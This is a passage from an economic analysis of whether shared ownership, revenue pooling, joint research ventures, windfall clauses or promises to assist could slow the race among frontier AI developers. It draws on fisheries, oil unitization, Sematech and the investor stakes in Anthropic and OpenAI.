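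Some Japanese fishermen also pool their income. The economists Jean-Philippe Platteau and Erika Seki studied shrimp boats in Toyama Bay, where fishermen pooled income mainly to avoid crowding on the best fishing grounds. A skipper in a pool can slack at the others' expense, although crews that work side by side can usually see who is slacking. A pool among AI companies would be partly intended to reduce effort, but a lab that keeps only a fraction of what it earns also has less reason to make its products useful or reliable.

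In Benchekroun and colleagues' production model, companies with stakes in each other sell less, and outsiders sell more. *On the impact of cross-ownership in a common property renewable resource oligopoly* (Dai, Benchekroun and Dahmouni, 2024) puts similar stakes into a model of a shared fish stock, where fishing less now can leave more to catch later. Suppose a stock grows by 20 percent a year as long as it is below half of what the sea can support. If the stock is at 30 percent of the sea's capacity, fishermen can catch 6 percent of capacity every year without shrinking it. At 40 percent, they can catch 8 percent.

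Dai and colleagues find that cross-ownership leads to a larger fish stock in the long run. If the fish breed slowly enough or the stock starts small, the industry also ends up catching more, so both companies and customers can gain. Companies outside the cross-ownership may even catch less for a time, because when few fish are left, the stakes can make each remaining one more valuable to them too.

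In AI, the nearest equivalent to a fish stock is safety knowledge, which builds up while developers wait. The comparison is limited because a larger fish stock gives the industry more to sell, while slower AI development may just mean that the same product arrives later and more safely.

### Research ventures and Sematech

Companies can also cooperate on research while they compete for customers. In 1988, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out when two companies would spend more on research if they set their budgets together. Suppose A's research lowers its own production costs by one dollar a unit and B's by β dollars, where β is the spillover. In their model, B's sales then change in proportion to

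2β − 1

B gains from its own lower costs but loses because A has become a stronger competitor. The two effects cancel out when β is one half. When β is higher, A's research helps B, so companies that consider each other's profits spend more on research, and they spend less when β is lower. AI companies that set their budgets together might therefore spend less on methods they can keep secret.

How a venture raises its money also matters. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang compare the arrangements that economists have modelled. In these models, members produce the most useful research when they share their results and commit to contributions that maximise their joint profit. They produce the least when they share results but each decides how much to contribute, because each can rely on the others to pay.

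Fourteen US chipmakers founded Sematech, the best-known American joint research venture, in 1987 and 1988 to improve their manufacturing methods. A 1984 law had relaxed antitrust rules for joint research. Each member had to pay 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Department of Defense paid about half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. Sematech could not sell chips, and its members continued their own research.

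Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared research spending by Sematech members with that of other American chipmakers in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. They estimated that Sematech led its members to cut research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's total. Spending should have risen if the main purpose had been to fund research that everyone could copy, so the cut suggests that Sematech mainly saved companies from doing the same work separately.

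Companies can spend less on research without slowing progress. If 14 companies test a machine together for $1 million instead of each spending $1 million to test it separately, they save $13 million in total and each learn as much as before. AI companies that shared research like this might not slow down, and could spend the savings on larger training runs.

The $300 million estimate is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow had data on only 6 of Sematech's 14 members. Flamm and Wang found errors in the published results, including an estimate that should have been close to zero, and found that some of the comparison companies didn't make chips. They added more companies and five more years of data. Their own estimates were very imprecise, but they still concluded that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

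Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech now gave cash grants to equipment suppliers instead of developing better manufacturing processes. The remaining members evidently found it worthwhile, since they kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996. Irwin and Klenow warn against giving Sematech too much credit for American chipmakers' recovery against their Japanese rivals. The dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and memory chips, in which Japan was strong, had become less important.

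Companies that meet to plan research can also use the meetings to collude. The economists Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts looked for signs of this in market shares. A research venture that only lowers costs should help its members win customers, while members that use it to raise prices should lose customers to outsiders. Direct competitors in large networks of ventures lost market share, as would be expected if they were colluding. Ventures between companies that didn't compete seemed to make them more efficient.

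Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland studied a 1993 change in US policy that made it easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by confessing. The change made collusion riskier but did not affect the value of joint research. Even so, companies in telecommunications and computing became about a third less likely to join a research venture, so some earlier ventures had probably attracted members partly by making collusion easier. The evidence of collusion is strongest for companies that compete directly, as the leading AI companies do.

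### Could AI companies make a pool work?

Pooling is easier when there are few parties, and four or five companies train the leading American models, compared with about 100 permit holders at Chignik. But each refusal would matter more. Chignik's co-op could manage without its best fishermen because each caught only 1 or 2 percent of the salmon, while an AI pool without the leading lab would leave out the company that sets the pace. Oklahoma could force reluctant drillers to join, but no such rule exists for AI companies.

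The members also need a total they can measure. Salmon and barrels of oil are easy to count, but AI revenue is harder to separate from other income, especially at Google and Meta, which use AI to improve their advertising businesses. If companies pooled only AI revenue, Google could keep more by recording income as advertising. If they pooled all profits, Google and Meta would have to share the earnings of large businesses that have little to do with the race. Owners of oil and gas in the same field had similar trouble comparing what each brought to the pool.

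Agreeing on shares would be harder still. Each lab knows more than its rivals about its own unreleased models, just as each driller knew more about its own lease. A lab that expects to have the best model next year has a reason to delay signing. Some labs are already ahead, so they can no longer negotiate in complete ignorance, as drillers did on unexplored land in Wyoming. But nobody knows who will lead in five years, so an agreement is probably easier to reach now than it will be later.

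Unlike drillers in a unitized oil field, AI companies that pooled revenue could still see how much each one earned. They could adjust their shares over time, which would make the agreement seem fairer to a company that pulled ahead. But if success brought a larger share, companies would have a reason to race again. Fixed shares avoid this, but only if courts enforce them. In the Chignik salmon fishery, a legal dispute that began before the first season eventually ended the pool.

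Outsiders are the greatest difficulty. Nobody without a lease can drill into an oil field, and Alaska kept independent boats away from the co-op's fish, so the co-op could wait for low tide without losing its share. No authority reserves part of the AI market for companies that wait, so Chinese developers, or an American company that refused to join, could keep going. Sematech's members pooled research to compete with strong outside rivals, and a pool of American AI companies could easily come to serve the same purpose.

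Even at Chignik, regulators, not the co-op, decided how many salmon to leave in the river. The co-op made that target cheaper and easier to meet. If AI companies had a limit on how fast they developed AI, a pool might help them keep to it in the same way. Without a limit, they would have to agree on one among themselves, which the fishermen never had to do.

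## Who owns whom among AI developers, and has it slowed them?

Several AI companies own large parts of others, though they have no common fund like the one at Chignik. Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, and each also owns about a seventh of Anthropic. Microsoft trains its own models too, and owns more of OpenAI than any other company. If shared stakes slow a race, signs of the slowdown might already be visible.

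### The stakes as of December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported from the final prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. Anthropic says in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it cannot fully foresee the conflicts of interest.

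OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its ownership figures are rougher. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, at 26 percent and Microsoft at 27 percent. Those numbers seem to predate the funding round of early 2026. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimated in March that the new shares would reduce Microsoft's stake to about 23 percent. The Japanese investment group SoftBank paid the last instalment of its investment on October 1, and *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (Sina, 2026) puts its total investment at $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13 percent. Amazon owns roughly 5 percent, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

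| Holder | Company | Stake | Votes | Does the holder sell rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | None | Yes (Nova) |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | None | Yes (Gemini) |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | About 2.6% in March | Probably none | Mainly sells chips |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | About 1.3% in March | Probably none | Yes (MAI) |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | 26% before the 2026 round | Appoints the board | No |
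| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 23% | Does not appoint the board | Yes (MAI) |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% | Does not appoint the board | No frontier model |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | Does not appoint the board | Yes (Nova) |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 4% | Does not appoint the board | Mainly sells chips |

The figures for the small Anthropic stakes are Siegler's estimates. Nvidia and Microsoft have since bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing.

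Amazon's interest in Anthropic is larger than the table shows because Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing. The contract evidently measures the stake differently from the prospectus, which puts it at 14.6 percent. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.6 percent.

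The notes rise and fall with Anthropic's value whether or not Amazon converts them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion at the end of September, of which $146.2 billion was notes. A lender normally has some protection if a company fails, because the company must repay its debts before shareholders get anything. But Amazon has invested only about $18 billion in all, so most of the notes' value would disappear along with the share price. 23.6 percent is therefore probably the better number for judging incentives.

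Google's stake in Anthropic is also limited, to 14.99 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if Google's latest $10 billion purchase had taken it over that threshold, the contract would have given it fewer shares and a note for the rest.

Google also has a small interest in xAI, another frontier developer, through an investment it did not make as a bet on AI. In 2015, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together bought just under 10 percent of the rocket company SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI. Google's part of that stake has probably shrunk as SpaceX issued new shares.

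Investment funds are common owners on a larger scale. Anthropic's backers include the venture firms Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures and Sequoia, and state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Nolan, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, June 2026). Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists Coatue, Dragoneer and Fidelity among the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round. Coatue, Dragoneer and Sequoia had backed OpenAI before that round, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The sizes of most of these holdings are not public.

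### A stake in one direction

If Google wins a customer and Anthropic loses $100 of profit as a result, Google bears $13.40 of that loss through its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic has no stake in Google, so it bears none of Google's loss if it wins the customer back. The rival weight is therefore about 0.13 for Google and zero for Anthropic.

In the calculation based on Gan's race between three equal labs, a 13.4 percent stake in one of two rivals would lower Google's hurdle from 8.25 to about 6.8 percent a month, while Anthropic's would stay at 8.25. If Google's managers gave the stake only a quarter of its full weight, Google's hurdle would be about 7.9. Even the larger effect is small next to the 4.25 that mutual stakes of 20 percent would produce.

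Whether the stronger or the weaker company owns the stake matters more if a tiny lead decides everything. In the two-company auction described earlier, winning is worth 100 to the stronger company and 80 to the weaker one, and total spending without stakes is 72. If Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, spending falls to about 55 when Anthropic is the stronger company but rises to about 76 when Google is. Karpf described Anthropic as the company that was winning in September, which would mean that Google's stake lowers spending, but Google could overtake Anthropic, and the same stake would then raise it.

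Most of the big investors in AI developers have partly hedged, but would still benefit more if one particular developer won. Amazon owns parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its holdings are unequal. If $100 of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would gain about $10 through its shares, or nearly $19 counting the notes. Microsoft would lose about $22. Only Nvidia is nearly indifferent, since it would lose less than $2 on Siegler's March figures.

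None of this gives Anthropic a financial reason to hold back for a rival's sake. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who has the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. Ordinary shareholders have the rest, but Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes unless the law requires them.

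In the standard formula for rival weight, Amazon's share in OpenAI adds nothing, because Amazon has no control over Anthropic. The founders have control, but they add nothing either unless they personally own shares in rivals. The formula is undefined for the trust, because the trustees own no shares in Anthropic or its rivals and it would divide zero by zero. The trustees own no shares by design, since their job is to weigh shareholders' interests against those of everyone else Anthropic's conduct affects.

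The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and has a large financial stake in it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the stake's value at the end of 2025. A nonprofit may care about much more than money, but the Foundation's financial interest is in OpenAI's success, and the outside investors who also own shares in Anthropic do not choose the board.

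### Owners who are also suppliers

Google and Amazon earn money from Anthropic by owning part of it, renting it computing power and selling its models to their cloud customers for a fee. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Google's shares in Anthropic may account for only a small part of the financial tie between the two companies, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Google's cloud instead of on Google's own Gemini model, which would have earned Google $40 of profit. Google keeps a $10 fee. Anthropic spends $60 on Google's computing power, which earns Google $15 of profit. Anthropic is left with a profit of $30, and Google's shares entitle it to $4 of that. Google therefore gets back $29 of the $40 it lost, and only $4 of the $29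 comes from the shares.

So the supply contract softens the rivalry between Google and Anthropic more than the stake does, but it doesn't necessarily slow either of them. A supplier earns more when its customer uses more, and therefore benefits when that customer is a lab that wants to train larger models sooner.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least roughly $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, though Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. OpenAI has made similar commitments, the largest being contracts of about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57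 Trillion* (2026). Amazon has $248 billion in contracts with the two labs combined.

Google gets the guaranteed minimum of $121.3 billion whether or not Anthropic hurries, so only spending above that minimum rewards speed. Suppose Anthropic hurried and bought another $10 billion of computing power from Google, and Google earned 30 cents on the dollar (again an invented figure). Google would make $3 billion, about 2 percent of what its stake was worth at the listing. As a shareholder and supplier, it would gain overall unless the haste cut Anthropic's value by more than that. This calculation leaves out any harm to Google's own business, which a serious accident could easily cause.

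Some of the investors' money also depends on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts Anthropic published with its filing let Google tie $30 billion of further funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the exact targets, so we can't tell how hard they would be to meet during a slowdown. But a lab that sells less because it released a model late could have to wait longer for the money.

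For the biggest suppliers, the contracts are still a small part of the business. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 4 percent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 1.5 percent of Amazon's. Their equity in Anthropic matters more to both companies. SpaceX is the exception, because Anthropic's yearly commitment to it equals 63 percent of its revenue. SpaceX owns xAI, which trains a competing frontier model, yet it now has a large financial interest in Anthropic's demand for computing power. This gives SpaceX a stronger interest in Anthropic's growth than many shareholdings would.

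### Paying for another competitor

The calculations so far treat the number of competitors as fixed, but the investments may have helped determine it. Amazon and Google put about $41 billion into Anthropic before its listing, or about 29% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company had raised. The two rivals also supplied many of its chips.

In Gan's high-risk case, a race between three labs ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for two labs. If Amazon's and Google's investments made Anthropic a third serious competitor, they could have added far more danger than a one-sided 13 percent stake would remove. The other $100 billion it raised suggests that Anthropic would have found backers anyway, at least in recent years. Amazon and Google were harder to replace early on, when few investors would put in billions of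 dollars.

Amodei would dispute that another competitor makes the race worse, arguing that a careful company at the frontier leads others to improve their safety practices. Amodei says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies take more interest in the practice. Gan's model can't include this effect because its labs are identical. Amodei also concedes that a company has more of this influence when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

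### What the holders did after investing

In the drug industry, investors who owned two competing startups often stopped funding the one that fell behind. AI investors have mostly kept funding competing developers instead. Amazon already owned a large part of Anthropic when it promised OpenAI $50 billion in February 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that investment along with $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia's computing power. In November, Nvidia and Microsoft bought more of Anthropic. Drug investors save money when they stop a duplicate project, but Amazon and Nvidia would lose a customer by doing the same.

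Google and Amazon have kept developing their own models while holding stakes in Anthropic. Google first invested around the start of 2023, released its first Gemini models that December and has replaced them several times since. Amazon first invested in 2023 and launched its Nova models in December 2024. Lichtenberg describes the period as three years in which both companies built models to compete with Anthropic.

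Their spending has grown quickly as well. In 2022, before Google's stake in Anthropic became public, Alphabet and Meta each spent about $32 billion on buildings, computers and other equipment. In 2025 Alphabet spent about $91 billion and Meta about $72 billion. Alphabet's spending grew more even though Meta has no known stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. If Google's stake had been slowing it down a great deal, one might have expected the opposite.

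The comparison is crude, though. Some of Alphabet's new data centres serve Anthropic, so its spending doesn't show how hard it is pushing Gemini. Meta also had its own reasons for spending what it did. Nobody can observe whether Google would have spent even more on Gemini without its stake in Anthropic.

Amazon's record is more ambiguous. Its Nova models have not been among the leading ones, perhaps because Amazon tried less hard when it already owned so much of Anthropic, as the theory would predict. Or Amazon may have started late and bought a share of a better lab because it was behind, in which case its weak position led to the stake. Siegler describes the technology companies' investments as hedges on their own AI work. A hedge can let a company relax or take bigger risks, because the company will still have its stake in another developer if its own models fail.

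### Who decided to delay Anthropic's next model?

The one clear case of a frontier company slowing down is Anthropic's delay of the main training of its next model. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to prevent thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

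Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei wrote that "we" made the decision to slow down, and did not present it as a request from an investor. Amazon and Google have no votes, so they could not have used them to order or block it. They also could not easily have left Anthropic short of money, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October. Anthropic's reason for slowing down was not a financial interest in its competitors, because it has no stake in Google or OpenAI and so had no share in whatever they gained from the delay.

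If anything, the supply contracts discouraged the delay. Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon come to about $3 billion for six weeks. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computing power, so it saves nothing by leaving the machines idle. It can use them to serve customers or do safety research, so the delay does not waste all of the money.

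Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. At the listing price, that would have added about $10 billion to the value of Google's stake. Investors may have thought that better security protected a valuable asset, or that six weeks hardly mattered. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders will always insist on speed.

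How much the company gave up depends on how much a six-week delay matters. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's milder contest, a lab's chance of winning drops from 33 to 31 percent if it falls six weeks behind two level rivals. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much less of an effect, with a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They think getting the risk very low would require many years of slowing down, and probably an agreement with China.

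The delay was still more than some readers of the October filing had expected. Mowshowitz had concluded from it that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. In the filing, Anthropic also made AI systems that help build their successors central to its business plan, and warned that it would lose to its rivals without them. A short delay is compatible with that plan, but a long one would be harder to reconcile with it. A stake in those rivals might have made a long delay easier to accept.

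### What regulators learned about influence

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using its power to demand documents. FTC staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to deal exclusively, and in some cases a share of revenue. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

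The FTC staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for the partnered developers to switch to another cloud, and let the cloud companies learn technical and business secrets that their competitors could not. In their report, the staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law, and they did not examine whether the partnerships made anyone train models faster or more slowly.

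The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether the partnerships amounted to mergers it could review. One test is "material influence", meaning enough influence to affect a company's commercial policy, even without control. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It had already closed its case on Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic was too small in Britain to meet the legal thresholds. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired control. These decisions don't settle whether a larger or mutual stake would be lawful.

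These findings fit the voting arrangements. A company can hold an eighth or a seventh of a rival and have no say in its decisions, while Microsoft gained influence by being an investor, main supplier and customer at once. The findings also date from when Anthropic was much smaller. Khan told the news site Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

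Information may matter more in a race. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms on their platforms, and that this information could help their competing efforts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if each company can find out quickly that the other has sped up. A company that rents out computing power might learn this early, because it may notice when a customer starts to use much more of it. But Google would learn about Anthropic this way and not the reverse, because Google can train Gemini on its own machines.

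### Separating the stake from the contract

A fair test of shared stakes would need two rivals that hold stakes in each other, have some control through those stakes, and do no other business together. No pair of frontier developers meets these conditions. The stakes in Anthropic are one-way and carry no votes. They also came with chips, cloud contracts and sales agreements, most of which reward growth. Google did not slow down after 2023, but that doesn't prove that mutual stakes would fail. If it had slowed down, it would have been hard to say why.

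The effect of a stake would be easier to identify if the stake changed while the contracts stayed the same. If Google sold half of its shares in Anthropic but kept supplying it with chips, and then pushed Gemini harder, that would be some evidence that the stake had been holding Google back. Such a sale would also create votes because, according to Anthropic's filing, the non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when an outsider buys them, although the founders would still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

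The nearest case so far is Microsoft, whose earlier agreement with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing AGI on its own. A new agreement in October 2025 removed that restriction, while Microsoft's stake fell only from roughly a third to 27 percent. The following month, Microsoft announced a team to build superintelligence. The restriction had apparently kept Microsoft out of the race, and the remaining stake was not enough to do so alone.

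## What could AI companies share: equity, revenue or computing?

Microsoft's history with OpenAI suggests the terms of a deal can matter as much as the size of the stake. AI companies could swap shares, promise to help whichever company gets close to AGI first, give away part of any enormous profit, take a share of each other's revenue, or run data centres together.

A useful arrangement would reduce the reward for arriving first, affect the people who decide how fast to go, and bind the main rivals. Ideally it would do this without softening price competition, because customers would pay for that. The arrangements compare as follows:

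| | Smaller reward for being first? | Reaches the people who decide? | Binds the main rivals? | Softens price competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share swap | Yes | Partly | Only those that swap | Usually |
| Promise to stop and assist | No | Yes, if they keep it | Only OpenAI so far | Yes, if a competitor leaves the market |
| Donating extreme profits | Slightly | Partly | Only if all sign | Hardly |
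| Share of a rival's revenue | Yes | Partly | Only those that sign | Yes, more than shares do |
| Building data centres together | No | No | Only members | Probably not |
| Dividing up chips together | No, but it limits speed directly | Yes | Only for the chips they pool | It could |

### Shares in a cautious leader

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that expects it could build world-changing AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar, and it wants to use that time to make its systems safe. Karnofsky suggests that Magma make deals with other developers, ranging from information sharing to full mergers. In one version, the other labs would hold equity in Magma, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

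These stakes go in one direction. In the calculation based on Gan's race, if each of two followers owned 20 percent of the leader and held no other stakes, the followers' hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 6.25 percent a month, but the leader's would stay at 8.25. The plan therefore depends on Magma already being cautious, as Karnofsky assumes. If the other labs doubted that, they would need Magma to take stakes in them too.

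A commenter on the essay questioned how strong the pressure to race is. The commenter argued that labs hardly know what they would do with great power, let alone whether they would use it better than their rivals. The other motives seemed mostly psychological to the commenter, so fairly small incentives might outweigh them. If so, even a modest stake could help, though perhaps not with a founder set on being first.

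### Should the company or its owner hold the stake?

A company can buy shares in its rival, or the person who controls the company can buy them personally. Suppose a founder controls company A and owns 20 percent of it. If A buys a tenth of company B, the founder's indirect share of B's profit is 2 percent. That is a tenth of the founder's 20 percent share of A's profit, so the rival weight is 0.1. If the founder buys that tenth of B personally, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The same stake has five times the effect, but the founder has to pay for all of it.

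The founder's personal stake also creates a conflict with A's other shareholders. Suppose going slower would cost A $100 million and earn B $250 million. The founder would lose $20 million on A and gain $25 million on B, so the founder would slow A down, and A's other shareholders would lose $80 million. If A held the stake itself, it would recover only $25 million of the $100 million it lost, so it would not slow down.

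*Strategic Stake Acquisitions in Rival Firms* finds the same trade-off in a general model. A controlling owner's personal stake in a rival softens competition more than a stake held by the company, but only the personal stake creates a conflict with other shareholders through which the owner can lose control of the company. Founders with a majority of the votes, like Zuckerberg at Meta, are harder to remove, so personal stakes might work unusually well in AI.

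Neither kind of stake necessarily affects safety decisions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also halt a model's release. A stake in a rival should therefore make no difference to those decisions, though it could still influence budgets and launch dates that nobody treats as safety issues.

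### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, and its agreement with California requires it to publish the document. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* counts the promise among the commitments that survived the company's 2025 restructuring. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published in April, leaves out the promise. In it, Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before it goes further. The California agreement also has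 no test for whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

If OpenAI kept the promise, the effect could be large. In Gan's high-risk case, going from three racing labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. If both followers stopped, the remaining lab would have no rivals, and its hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent a month, the same as under a common rule. However, the promise doesn't reduce the reward for arriving first, and could even increase it, because the winner would also get its former rivals' help.

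OpenAI's investors would get nothing in return for stopping, which makes the promise hard to keep. A stake in the leader could compensate them. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the follower has a 30 percent chance of winning it, and racing carries a 40 percent risk of an accident that destroys the prize. Racing is then worth 18 to the follower and 42 to the leader. If the follower stopped and this removed the danger, the leader would win the full 100. Giving the follower a stake in the leader of between 18 and 58 percent would then leave both companies better off than racing.

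### Giving away extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to donate part of any profit that is enormous compared with the world economy. Their illustrative scheme works like income tax brackets. A company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profits above that. A company with a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would donate about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profit.

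The money would go to good causes, such as supporting people who lose their jobs to AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned about inequality. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause would also make a race safer. They added it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival. Suppose the winner donates a share *t* of its prize, and every company values a donated dollar at *v* times a dollar it keeps. The clause then multiplies enmity by

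(1 − t) / (1 − t + tv)

If the winner donates half of its prize and companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents, enmity falls to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent of its former level. In the earlier three-team race with full enmity, where nobody knows any team's ability, the donation would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 47 percent. Donating a tenth, as in the $5 trillion example, would cut it to just under 65 percent.

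If companies don't value the donations at all, a flat pledge has no effect in this model. It shrinks both the prize for winning and what the winner would lose in a disaster, and the two changes cancel out. A stake in a rival, however, works even on companies that care only about money.

The brackets in the original proposal avoid some of this problem because they take most from whoever pulls far ahead. In Gan's model, this would lower the hurdle even if the labs did not care about the good causes that received the money. If the commercial leader had to give away a fifth of its prize but every lab kept all of its ordinary income, the hurdle would fall from 8.25 to about 7.4 percent a month. If the leader had to give away half, the hurdle would fall to 5.75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 58 percent instead of 75.

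Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. Suppose a leader knows how far ahead it is and would otherwise accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. If it values a donated dollar at 60 cents, pledging to donate 62.5 percent of the prize would make full safety its best choice and raise its expected payoff from 50 to 75 percent of the prize. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway would only lose by signing.

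Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that companies don't wait for others to sign first. No company would then risk being the only one to give up money, but a single refusal would block the arrangement. Collecting the money could also be difficult, since a company rich enough to owe it might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has made wealth extremely concentrated. This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent inequality, but it also means the clause barely affects competition for customers today.

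### A share of revenue or a share of profit

Google and Amazon receive a share of a rival's revenue through the fees they charge for selling Claude on their clouds, whereas a shareholding gives them a share of its profit. Hervas-Drane and Shelegia (2022), in *Price competition with a stake in your rival*, compared the two arrangements in a market where some customers are loyal to one of two sellers and the rest buy from whichever is cheaper.

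Suppose A and B each spend $20 to serve a customer, and A receives 15 percent of B's profit. At a price of $22, A earns $2 by serving the customer itself and only 30 cents if B does, so A has good reason to undercut B. Now suppose A receives 15 percent of B's revenue instead. If B makes the sale, A gets $3.30 and pays none of the costs, so it would rather let B have the customer. The lowest price at which A would still compete for the sale is

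(A's cost − A's share of B's cost) / (1 − A's share of B's revenue)

With the profit share, this is (20 − 3)/0.85, or $20, the same as without a stake. With the revenue share, it is 20/0.85, or $23.53. B won't go below $23.53 either, because it keeps only 85 percent of the price and pays the full $20 cost.

Hervas-Drane and Shelegia find that a revenue share always leads to higher prices than a profit share of the same size. A small profit share can even lower prices if the company that holds it was already the more aggressive competitor, because the share makes the two companies more evenly matched. They recommend that regulators look more closely at revenue-sharing fees between competitors.

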